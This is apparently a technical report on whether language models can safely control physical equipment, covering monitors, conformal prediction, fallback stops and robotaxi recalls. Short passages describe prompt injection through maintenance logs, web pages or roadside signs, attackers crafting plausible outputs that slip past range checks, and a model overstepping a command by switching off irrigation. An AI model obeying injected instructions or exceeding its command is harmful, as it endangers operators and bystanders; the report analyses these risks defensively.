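| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |

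These rates are shares of the questions each model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed on 11% of the other 42%, so about 5% of its answers overall were wrong guesses. Argon answered only 48% correctly, but its wrong guesses came to only about 2% of all questions. For a design that depends on the model abstaining, Argon's tendency to abstain could matter more than Carbon's higher accuracy. However, these are factual questions, and the rates could be quite different for valve settings or lane changes.

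A benchmark in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that kind of work. It tests whether language models can extract the important details from air traffic controllers' instructions to pilots. The researchers presented the study at EMNLP, a language processing conference, on 24 October 2026, according to Voss (2026) in *AI Safety Failures Standard Metrics Miss*.

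Five air traffic controllers labelled 500 instructions from American and European radio traffic, marking the actions and details such as callsigns, altitudes and runways. Eight models then had to produce the same labels. Forty controllers in China, Singapore and India rated how serious it would be to miss each kind of detail, and the researchers used these ratings to weight the scores. Callsigns, runways and altitudes received a weight of 1, and speeds and radio frequencies 0.4.

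With an ordinary average, many correct details can make up for a wrong altitude. Chang and colleagues therefore score each action as

score = exp( Σ *w*ᵢ ln(*ε* + *m*ᵢ) / Σ *w*ᵢ ),

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of a detail, *m*ᵢ is 1 if the model recovered it and 0 if not, and *ε* is 0.00001. If the missed details carry a share *s* of the total weight, the score comes to about 10⁻⁵ˢ. Missing 8% of the weight lowers it to about 0.4, and missing 32% lowers it to less than 0.03. In one of their examples, a model gives flight level 250 instead of 240, an error of 1,000 feet. A weighted average still awards 0.68, but the new score is 0.02. On a sample of 200 outputs, the new score also tracked controllers' own judgements better than the usual measure did, with a correlation of 0.68 against 0.44.

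GPT-5.4 did best among the models given only a basic prompt. It scored 0.74 on the usual measure and 0.54 on the new one, and got every action and required detail right for 44% of the instructions. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, did so for 8%. The models were particularly weak on conditions, such as "after RIVER" in "Climb to flight level 350 after RIVER." The pilot must wait until the aircraft has passed a point called RIVER, but without those two words could climb immediately. Four models with basic prompts recovered on average only 19% of the conditions. Adding rules and worked examples raised this to 54%.

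The strict scoring makes some errors look worse than they are. Many answers that failed on a heading contained the right number but attached it to a neighbouring part of the instruction. But the models worked from text, and *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026), an earlier study by the same group, found that performance fell about tenfold under realistic voice conditions.

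Pilots repeat instructions back so that controllers can catch misunderstandings. In a second task, Chang and colleagues gave models 1,000 constructed readbacks and asked them to rate the danger of any error. GPT-4o mini rated the danger too low in 46% of cases and Qwen-Plus in 5%, although the two had scored almost the same on the first task. Extra training on weighted examples helped three small models tell correct readbacks from faulty ones about 94% of the time, but they still underrated the danger in 6% to 8% of cases. The researchers put errors into 70% of the readbacks, so these figures are not failure rates for real traffic. Models newer than GPT-5.4 may do better.

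### Output nobody asked for

A valve that opens without a command is a familiar hazard in a chemical plant. A language model can also cause an action that nobody commanded by responding to noise. For example, Claude chose a lane change when given an empty transcript.

A model can also do more than it was asked. For example, a model told to lower the temperature in a greenhouse might open the vents but also switch off the irrigation. Designers can limit the damage by giving the model access only to the actuators it needs, which here would exclude the irrigation.

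### Model updates and manipulated input

A supplier can change a hosted model without touching the customer's equipment, so engineers may not get to check the new model first, as they can check the part number of a replacement sensor. Suppliers also replace models quickly. Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, reports that Google replaced Gemini 4 Argon with Gemini 4 Neon in its Gemini app in November 2026. That change was public and concerned a consumer app, but a control system that requests a supplier's latest model could undergo the same kind of change while it is running.

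A newer model can be better overall but worse at a particular job. GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 points over its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' general index but lost 14 on one coding test because it omitted key facts more often. Guess rates also change between versions, rising from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Designers who based a fallback on how often one version abstains would have to retest it with the next.

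A model's behaviour can change even when its name stays the same. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that identical open-weight models have performed differently at different hosts. The differences are consistent with variations in prompt templates, serving software and numerical precision, which a host may reduce to save money. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes a method that detects such substitutions by comparing outputs. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by keeping a copy of the model on its own hardware and changing it only after new tests. Its own changes still need care, because further training on apparently harmless data had unintended effects in 2023 work cited by Feakins and colleagues.

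Attackers can make a model fail through prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in material the model reads, such as a maintenance log or a web page. The model then follows those instructions as if they came from the operator. A model that takes in camera images might follow words on a roadside sign in the same way. Feakins and colleagues list prompt injection among the risks for cars but did not test it.

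Spare copies of a model give little protection against deliberate manipulation, because an attacker can choose when to attack, and one malicious text can mislead every copy that reads it. The attacker can also aim for a plausible output that stays within the permitted range.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every possible next token a score *z*, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

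*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

The setting *T* is called the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible, "open" with a score of 2 and "close" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "open" 73% of the time and "close" 27%. At 0.5 the split is 88% to 12%, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "open" approaches 100%. Engineers can remove this source of variation by setting the temperature to zero, which means the software always takes the highest-scoring token. They can also fix the seed, the starting number of the random generator, so that the random choices are the same on every run.

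Small differences can remain because computers round their results. A machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The chips that run language models keep more digits, but they perform a huge number of additions, and the order can vary. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes after that may differ.

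The order varies mostly because servers process each request in a batch with other people's requests, and the size of the batch can affect how the chip splits up its sums. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarises work by He and the company Thinking Machines Lab, who found that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch. The user sees variation because the same request lands in different batches. *DiFR* (2025) describes another cause in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. Those parts have limited capacity, so a token's route can depend on what else is in the batch.

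These differences are rare. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports that across thousands of requests to OpenAI's service with fixed seeds, the outputs diverged at only a small number of token positions. A single divergence can still change what the equipment does if it falls on a flight level or the word "left".

Engineers can remove the remaining variation with batch-invariant software, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. It gives identical results as long as the model, the software and the type of chip stay the same. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) confirms that systems have achieved outputs identical to the last bit, but with a trade-off. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that higher numerical precision reduces rounding errors but does not guarantee the same result. A model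 on a car's own computer has an advantage because it need not share a batch with other users' requests.

### Repeatable but still unpredictable

Repeatability makes investigations easier because engineers can replay an incident and get the same output, but it does not tell them what the model will do with an input they have never tried. Hash functions, which turn a file into a short code, are a simple example. The same file always gives the same code, but changing one letter gives a completely different code that can only be found by running the function. Language models respond far more smoothly than that, but for a large model engineers cannot in practice calculate which small changes to the input will alter a decision.

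Chang and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, but the results still changed a lot when the researchers changed the instructions. GPT-4o mini underrated the danger in 46% of readbacks, and in 5% after they added rules and worked examples. In the extraction task, however, adding rules to the examples lowered the average score of four models from 0.64 to 0.60.

A car's cameras almost never record exactly the same image twice, so nearly every input on the road is new. Engineers can predict how a thermostat will respond to an untested temperature because they know its rule. If it stays off at 81 °C and switches on at 79 °C, they can work out what it will do at 75 °C. But they can't infer from two correct answers by a language model that it will answer a third, similar question correctly.

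## Can a system detect in time that the model is wrong?

Engineers cannot predict every answer a language model will give, so they add a runtime monitor, which checks the model while the equipment runs and can start the fallback. A timer reliably detects a missing answer, but current monitors for answers that are well-formed but wrong miss many errors, raise many false alarms, or both.

*Progress Probes P²* (2026), a paper on vision-language-action models, gives a definition that fits most monitors. A monitor turns everything it has observed up to time *t* into a score *s*(*t*) and raises an alarm as soon as *s*(*t*) exceeds a threshold *δ*. Lowering the threshold catches more errors, and catches them sooner, but also causes more false alarms. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that is always in alarm catches every error.

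### Timeouts and fixed rules

In the earlier motorway example, the car left its lane after 1.2 seconds and the backup needed 0.5 seconds to take over. A timer that detects missing commands can therefore wait at most 0.7 seconds. Any check that holds an answer back must fit into the same 0.7 seconds, so if the model takes 0.5 seconds to answer, the monitor has 0.2 seconds to check it.

Format and range checks easily meet such time limits. If a valve command must be a number from 0 to 100, a format check rejects "about half open" and a range check rejects 140. Engineers can test these rules at every boundary, and the rules cause few false alarms if the range is right.

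*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) distinguishes checks on the form of a language model's output from checks that enforce rules about the task. For example, a rule that forbids cooling until a sensor detects the end of the reaction would catch the earlier error in which a model cooled a vessel too soon. Someone has to think of each rule in advance, and the plant needs a sensor that can detect the condition. Ferrando also describes a monitor that makes the model try again after a violation, which helps only if there is time for a second answer.

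### Physical plausibility

Software can also check whether the equipment can physically do what the model proposes. At 120 km/h, a bend with a radius of 100 metres requires a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r* = 33.3²/100, or about 11 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. A monitor can reject that path without any data about the scene.

A robot's plans and movements give similar clues that its model is wrong. Many robot models plan a series of movements, carry out the first few, and then plan again. One model in *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) plans 50 movements and carries out five. Successive plans overlap, so a monitor can measure how much they differ for the same moments. A large difference suggests that the model has lost control of the task. Very small movements suggest that the robot is stuck, and very large ones suggest that it is moving erratically.

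Ma and colleagues consider these three signals too noisy to rely on alone. They use the signals to train a detector initially, then refine it with runs in which people have marked when the failure began. A robot that reaches smoothly for the wrong cup would show none of the three signals.

### Comparison with a second source

A monitor can compare the model's output with another sensor, a mathematical model of the plant or a second AI model. This works only to the extent that the two sources make different mistakes. Suppose two models are each wrong in 1% of decisions. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 0.01% of decisions. If they share half their mistakes, both are wrong in 0.5%, 50 times as often. When they also give the same wrong answer, the comparison cannot detect the error.

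When a driving model writes out its reasons, a less demanding check is to compare the stated reason with the path. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested this on 150 hand-checked pairs of reasons and paths from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. Four AI models judged whether each path matched the stated manoeuvre. They were scored by F1, which combines the share of mismatches found with the share of alarms that were correct, and is 1 for a perfect monitor. The judges scored 0.56 to 0.62 when given only the path's coordinates, and 0.65 to 0.82 when also given its position relative to the lanes. They improved partly because they no longer mistook an ordinary curve for a lane change.

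A mismatch between the model's stated reason and its path is a useful warning. Among the 100 pairs with reliable reasons, 27% of the mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 3% of the matching ones. But the other 50 reasons were unreliable, mostly because they misdescribed the scene. One described a car in the next lane as directly ahead. The same model writes the reason and the path, so a misreading can affect both, and a path that follows a wrong reason passes the check. Yu and colleagues also report frequent false alarms, and conclude that this check is not a complete safety monitor.

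### Unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can check whether the input resembles the model's training data, instead of judging the answer. An input that doesn't is called out-of-distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. Its designers did not plan for Chinese signs. They did plan for rare European signs, but the training set may contain too few pictures of them. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that was in the training set because of how its developers trained it. A monitor that measures distance from the training pictures has a good chance of flagging a Chinese sign, but may well miss a sign that was in the training set but that the model failed to learn.

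Unfamiliar inputs can also come from faults and changes in the surroundings. Hodge and colleagues mention blurred camera images, a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night, and software designed for Celsius that receives Fahrenheit.

An unfamiliar input does not always lead to a wrong answer. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection in robots, argues that treating every unseen situation as a failure is too restrictive for general-purpose robot models, which often meet new tasks. A monitor this strict would also switch off a language model in the unusual scenes that designers chose it to interpret.

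### The model's own uncertainty

A low probability for the token a language model chose may indicate uncertainty. A monitor can also have the model answer several times and measure how much the answers differ, or have it output a confidence estimate.

*SAFE* compared several such signals on simulated robot tasks that were not in the monitors' training data. The table gives the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen failed run above a randomly chosen successful one, so 50% is no better than random guessing. OpenVLA and π₀-FAST are vision-language-action models.

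| Signal | OpenVLA | π₀-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 54% | 69% |
| Disagreement among ten sampled actions | 65% | 75% |
| Internal features closer to past failures than to past successes | 69% | 85% |
| Small network trained on the internal features | 72% | 84% |

Token probabilities did worst. Disagreement among sampled actions did better, but sampling ten instead of one made π₀-FAST 2.2 times slower. The small network that *SAFE* proposes added less than a millisecond, but it needs access to the model's internal features, which suppliers of hosted models do not usually give customers.

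Stated confidence needs no such access, but Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found it misleading over long tasks. They had two small open-weight models carry out simulated household chores of up to 50 steps and state at each step how likely they were to succeed. Over the last ten steps, Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its chances by 42 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B by 83. A simple step counter predicted failure better than either model's stated confidence, because failing runs tend to last longer. Llama's confidence was generally higher in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded.

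At their first error, both models also stated high confidence in their action, averaging about 85%. In the household simulator, they later regained the lost progress in about 60% of these runs, but they completed the task in 10% or fewer because they had used up too many steps.

A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also overconfident in a shorter question-answering test. It overestimated its chances by 25 points early in a run and by 61 points late, although the late figure comes from only 13 observations. Google has since released newer models, which may do better.

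Engineers can correct a model's average overconfidence by adjusting its stated confidence to match past results, but the adjusted figures may still not be useful. When Lin and colleagues did this for Llama, the corrected forecast matched the overall success rate nearly perfectly, but it was almost the same at every step and could not be used to tell which runs would fail.

### Conformal prediction

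Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns an unreliable confidence score into a decision rule with a guaranteed error rate. For a robot that chooses between possible actions, it works as follows:

1. **Collect a calibration set.** Engineers gather *n* cases with known right answers, say 99 instructions to the robot.
2. **Score each case.** The score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If the model gave it 70%, the score is 0.3, and a higher score means a worse result.
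3. **Set the threshold.** If the engineers accept a failure rate *α*, they sort the scores and take the *k*-th smallest, where *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. With 99 cases and *α* = 10%, *k* is 90. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.8.
4. **Apply it to new cases.** The robot keeps every action whose score is at most 0.8, meaning that the model gives it a probability of at least 20%. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks for help.

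The guarantee, called coverage, is that the remaining actions include the right one with probability at least 1 − *α*. It depends on the new case coming from the same source as the 99 calibration cases. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor model leaves more actions in the set, so the robot asks for help more often.

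Very low failure rates require large calibration sets. For *α* = 1 in 10,000, the formula needs at least 9,999 cases. With fewer cases, *k* is larger than *n*, so no calibration score is high enough to serve as the threshold. The robot must then keep every action and always ask for help.

### KnowNo, a robot that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied conformal prediction to planning with a language model. Roboticists were already using the method to detect faults and predict trajectories. In the paper's system, KnowNo, the model proposes several next steps and picks between them as in a multiple-choice test. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and both a plastic and a metal bowl are on the counter, two options may pass the confidence threshold, and the robot asks which bowl to use.

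The steps of a task depend on each other, which violates the assumption behind the ranking argument, so Ren and colleagues treat a whole task as one case and score it by its worst step. *CoFineLLM* (2025), a later robot planner, does the same.

KnowNo was calibrated on 400 cases. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food with a target success rate of 75%. It completed 74% of 50 tasks, compared with 38% when it could not ask for help, but it asked at least once in 92% of the tasks. Asking for help that often is acceptable for sorting toys, but not for a machine that has to decide within a second.

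KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of action but not its execution. In an office kitchen, the plans were right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only about three-quarters of the tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly.

### False alarms or missed failures

More recent work uses conformal prediction to set alarm thresholds. The choice of calibration cases determines which error the guarantee limits. *SAFE* calibrates on successful runs, so its guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a similar limit on the probability of any false alarm during a whole successful run. If each run took a minute, a 5% limit would allow up to three false alarms an hour on average.

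*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) aims to limit missed failures instead. The monitor gives a vision-language model a camera image with the car's planned path drawn on it, and the model classifies the path as safe or unsafe. A path counts as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds causes a collision. The researchers set a target of catching 90% of unsafe paths and tested two small open-weight models on 15,321 simulated frames from scenarios not used for calibration.

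| Version | Qwen: unsafe paths caught | Qwen: safe paths flagged | Cosmos: unsafe paths caught | Cosmos: safe paths flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated model | 4.6% | 0.3% | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Calibrated on safe and unsafe paths together | 70.9% | 15.4% | 66.7% | 11.9% |
| Calibrated on each separately | 89.6% | 51.8% | 88.4% | 44.5% |

Calibration brought both models close to the target, but they then flagged about half of all safe paths. Calibration mainly moves the threshold, so a model that cannot separate safe paths from unsafe ones can catch nearly all the unsafe ones only by flagging many safe ones too. The false-alarm rate might be lower in ordinary traffic, since the test scenarios involved hard braking, pedestrians in the road and obstructions.

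### Where the guarantee breaks

The guarantee no longer holds when new cases stop resembling the calibration cases. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changes in surroundings, operators, hardware wear and sensor drift as possible causes. A model update could have the same effect, because the new version may give different scores. The guarantee also does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker.

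*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a real robot arm, with new objects, clutter and changed lighting. With the model π₀, the *SAFE* monitor had an F1 score of 0.41, averaged over a range of thresholds. Adding altered scenes and reworded instructions to its training and calibration data raised this to 0.54. But a rule that labelled every run a failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed. With π₀-FAST, the original monitor scored 0.75, the improved one 0.81 and the rule 0.77. Preparing for expected changes helps, but with π₀ the improved monitor was still not good enough to be useful.

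The equipment's own response can also change the data. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a guarantee may become invalid when designers use the calibrated limits to adjust a controller, because the adjusted controller produces different situations. For example, if a car keeps a longer gap after calibration, other cars will cut in more often.

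Statisticians can correct for some changes by giving more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the new conditions. The weights are hard to calculate for complex data such as camera images, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) cites this as a reason such methods are little used in practice. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses estimated weights and a simplified formula, and acknowledges that the formal guarantee no longer strictly applies as a result.

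Even when the guarantee holds, it holds only on average. If one case in ten is foggy, 90% coverage could mean 95% in clear weather and 45% in fog. Marques and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, no method can use a finite amount of data to guarantee coverage for every individual input.

### How early the alarm comes

A monitor also has to raise the alarm while the fallback can still help. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors for robot arms on speed and balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. In one simulated test, Diff-DAgger raised its first alarm 16% of the way through a failed run on average, but its balanced accuracy was only 53%, barely better than chance. In another test, FIPER had a balanced accuracy of 81%, but its alarms came on average 81% of the way through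 a failed run, counting a missed failure as 100%.

Liu and colleagues' own monitor, ReAP, looks for signs of failure in the current camera image and predicts what the planned movement will lead to before the robot makes it. Across four simulated tests, its balanced accuracy averaged 80% and its alarms came 41% of the way through a run. On a real robot, it reached 71% for folding cloth, 80% for picking up cubes and 90% for stacking plates. The researchers only recorded these alarms and let the robot continue, so the experiment does not show how many failures an intervention would have prevented.

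The monitors also differed in computing time. On a data-centre chip, ReAP's image check took about 10 milliseconds, while Diff-DAgger took 776 milliseconds, including the time to run the robot model. Diff-DAgger would therefore exceed the 700 milliseconds available in the motorway example.

### Why most alarms can be false

Most of these tests contain many failures, whereas a usable control system should fail rarely. This makes a large difference to what an alarm means. Suppose a model makes one wrong decision in 10,000, and a monitor catches 99% of wrong decisions and falsely flags 1% of correct ones. In a million decisions:

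| | Decisions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | 99 |
| Correct | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, slightly less than 1%. At one decision a second, the monitor raises about 36 false alarms an hour, while the model makes a wrong decision about once every three hours.

No monitor in the studies above performs nearly as well as this imaginary one. The calibrated Qwen monitor caught 89.6% of unsafe paths and flagged 51.8% of safe ones. If one path in 10,000 were unsafe and the rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 5,800 would be real. A monitor that checked one path a second would raise nearly 1,900 false alarms an hour.

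Designers should therefore start from the number of false alarms per hour that the equipment can tolerate, set the threshold to match, and then measure how many errors the monitor still catches. For half the alarms in the example to be real, the monitor could flag only about one in 10,000 correct decisions, a hundred times fewer than before. With the threshold moved that far, the monitor would usually miss many more errors.

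The right threshold also depends on how much harm a spurious trip does. In the example there are 101 false alarms for every real one. Even if the fallback always prevents the harm, triggering it at every alarm is worthwhile only if an undetected error does more than about 100 times as much harm as a spurious trip. A low threshold can make sense for a mild response, such as slowing down slightly, but a hard stop on a motorway needs much stronger evidence. Marques and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which the response to a path that their monitor classifies as unsafe differs from the response to one it classifies as possibly safe and possibly unsafe.

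Designers can also make the system wait for several alarms in a row before it responds. Requiring three would reduce false alarms from 36 an hour to about one in 280 hours if they were independent, but they are not, because a scene that confuses the monitor now will probably still confuse it a second later. At one decision a second, the third alarm also comes two seconds after the first, and by then the car in the motorway example has left its lane.

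### ISO/IEC TR 5469 on detection and switching

Clause 10.2.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints in full, describes ways to detect when a system should switch away from an AI component. In the basic design, a monitor detects potentially unsafe actions and the system acts to stay in a safe state. The monitor may itself use AI, but the designers must then justify the design based on how independent the monitor is from the component it monitors. A second language model trained on similar data would be hard to justify as independent.

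The clause describes three places to look for errors, each with its own weaknesses:

- **Inputs.** Simple limits on the input are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, especially when the input has many dimensions, as a camera image does. Tiny deliberate changes to an image can also mislead a neural network.
- **Outputs.** A monitor can compare the output with a known boundary or with an alternative model. This can catch errors on familiar inputs as well as unfamiliar ones.
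- **Internal state.** The strength of activity inside the network can indicate confidence, but engineers must calibrate it carefully. The clause warns that classifiers often fail silently, with "incorrect but confident outputs".

Designers should consider which faults the monitor detects, how those faults appear during operation, how different monitors perform on benchmarks, and what intervention follows an alarm. The clause sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-alarm rate, so designers have to justify the rates they choose for their equipment.

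For moving equipment, detecting an error in time also means that the system can still reach a safe state when the monitor triggers the switch. Suppose a car is travelling at 120 km/h and a monitor detects that its path leads into an obstacle 50 metres ahead. The alarm is correct but too late, because stopping in that distance would take a deceleration of about 11 m/s², which ordinary tyres cannot provide. The monitor would have to raise the alarm earlier, when there is less evidence that the path is wrong.

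## When is stopping safe, and when does it cause harm?

An alarm helps only if the response to it does less harm than the error would have done. Engineers usually choose to stop the equipment, which is the right default for many plants and machines but the wrong one for a ventilator. For vehicles, the harm depends on where and how they stop.

### The case for stopping

Railways have stopped trains this way for well over a century. On a train with automatic air brakes, air pressure in a pipe along the carriages holds the brakes off. If a coupling breaks and the pipe separates, the pressure drops and the brakes come on in both halves of the train. Many mechanical presses similarly need power to keep the clutch engaged, and a spring applies the brake when the power goes. In the reactor from the earlier sections, springs close the feed valves, so a broken wire, a blown fuse or a crashed computer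 has the same effect as pressing the stop button.

A stop like this is also easy to test. Engineers check whether the reactor's valves close when the pressure passes its limit, how long they take to close, and whether the reaction dies away afterwards. None of these tests involves the language model that sets the temperature, so the results still hold if the supplier replaces the model.

A pressure trip also avoids most of the problem of detecting the model's errors. A monitor has to judge whether the model's answers are right, but a pressure switch only has to measure the pressure in the vessel. It works equally well whether the model, a jammed valve or a tired operator caused the rise. This approach requires a simple measurement that gives enough warning and a stop that removes the danger. A car has no single measurement that can serve this purpose.

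### Equipment that cannot simply stop

A walking robot keeps its balance by adjusting its joints many times a second, so it can fall if an emergency stop cuts the power to its motors. A 70-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres releases about 550 joules, roughly as much as a 6-kilogram bowling ball dropped from 9 metres. An emergency stop that protects people around a bolted-down robot arm could therefore injure someone standing next to a walking robot. A better default is to lower the robot into a crouch with a simple balance controller and then cut the power, but the motors and sensors must keep working for a few more seconds.

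On a power grid, generation has to match consumption at every moment. Shutting down a power station may protect that station, but the others must make up the difference. Until they do, the grid's frequency falls at a rate of about

*f*₀ × Δ*P* / (2 × *H* × *G*),

where *f*₀ is the normal frequency, Δ*P* is the lost power, and *G* is the capacity of the generators still running. *H* is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in their spinning parts could supply their full output. Suppose a 50 Hz grid with 30 gigawatts of running generators and an *H* of 4 seconds loses 1.5 gigawatts. The frequency then falls by about 0.3 Hz per second. If nothing responded, it would take about three seconds to reach 49 Hz, the level at which grids in continental Europe start disconnecting customers automatically. Grid operators keep reserves for losses of this size. The reserves might not be enough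 if many stations used the same language model and all shut down when its supplier had an outage.

### Minimal risk manoeuvres

A minimal risk manoeuvre brings a vehicle from a fault to a minimal risk condition. The simplest is to brake in the lane, which requires little more than working brakes and some steering. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2020 "Blind Safe Stop" for a car that has lost all external positioning. It uses only wheel-speed and steering-angle sensors. Pulling onto the hard shoulder leaves the car in a safer place, but the car has to find the shoulder, check that it is clear, and steer across any lanes in between. Driving on to the next exit leaves the car somewhere safer still, but requires the most from a car that has just developed a fault.

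Zheng and colleagues' formal definition sets two requirements for a fail-safe manoeuvre. The vehicle must stay within safe limits until it reaches the minimal risk condition, and it must reach that condition in finite time and stay there. Braking hard in front of a lorry can violate the first requirement, and moving off again too soon violates the second.

A car can prepare its stop in advance. Before the car commits to the next stretch of road, software checks whether a safe stop would still be possible from there. If the check fails, the car carries out the last stop that passed. Zheng and colleagues describe research by Pek and Althoff that makes these checks fast enough to run while driving. The guarantee of a safe stop assumes that other road users behave as the software's model predicts, for example by obeying traffic rules. Zheng and colleagues warn that if they behave differently,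 the manoeuvre "itself might provoke a collision", but did not measure how often this happens.

Braking hard to a stop can cause a rear-end collision. For example, a car is travelling at 120 km/h with another car 33 metres, or one second, behind it. The driver behind travels 50 metres during a 1.5-second reaction time and another 93 metres while braking at 6 m/s², so needs 143 metres to stop. If the car in front also brakes at 6 m/s², it stops after 93 metres. The driver behind then has only 93 + 33 = 126 metres and hits it. If the car in front brakes at 3 m/s² instead, it stops after 185 metres and the driver behind has 218 metres. The gentler stop is safer for both of them, provided the backup can keep control for the 11 seconds it takes.

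Shinde and colleagues want developers to test these manoeuvres by deliberately causing faults. Each test should record how quickly the car detected the fault, when it began the manoeuvre, when it reached the minimal risk condition, and where it stopped. A test does not count as a success if the car stops but creates a new hazard for others. They base the grade on a cautious estimate of the success rate instead of the raw figure. For example, 60 successes in 60 tests support a claim of about 95% at the usual confidence level. They leave the pass mark to be chosen for each type of vehicle and road.

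### The Cruise car that moved after stopping

Robotaxi incidents are the best available evidence of how these defaults work in traffic. The accounts describe how whole vehicles behaved, and none shows that a language model caused the incident.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 11 km/h. When Cruise recalled 950 cars that November, it said in its report to the US road safety regulator that its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and so made the car pull out of traffic.

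Pulling over is usually better than stopping in a live lane, but in this case it was much worse. The car pulled over because it had misidentified what it hit. A rule never to move after a collision would have prevented the dragging without requiring the car to classify the impact. That rule would also leave a car with a scratched bumper blocking a motorway lane until someone moved it.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

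Waymo's cars made the opposite mistake in April and May 2026, when they kept driving where they should have stopped or turned away. Waymo's filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes six events in Phoenix in which cars did not recognise closure signs on the ramps and drove past them into planned construction zones on the freeway. Another seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in San Francisco, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. Waymo told NHTSA that the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The 13 events caused no collisions or injuries.

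In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 of its driving systems. According to NHTSA's recall letter (2026), the software could let a car enter a closed construction zone and "continue driving at speed". Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy.

The problem came back in November. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). On 6 November, the highway patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 to clear debris. A Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. Officers closed the gap, and the car went back to the queue (Potter, *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*).

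On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. A spokesperson told KQED that the company's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 20 November, Waymo issued two more recalls (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). They covered all 4,488 of its driverless cars, which could enter closed freeway lanes and fail to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

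The Phoenix cars did not recognise any reason to stop, so a well-designed stopping manoeuvre was of little use. Braking may also not be enough once a car is inside a work zone, because workers and machinery may be moving around it. The hand-signal fault is more like the Cruise collision, because in both cases the car could stop but did not stay stopped when it should have.

### A hundred cars stopped in Wuhan

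On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped all over the Chinese city of Wuhan. Police began receiving reports of blocked roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic police officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026).

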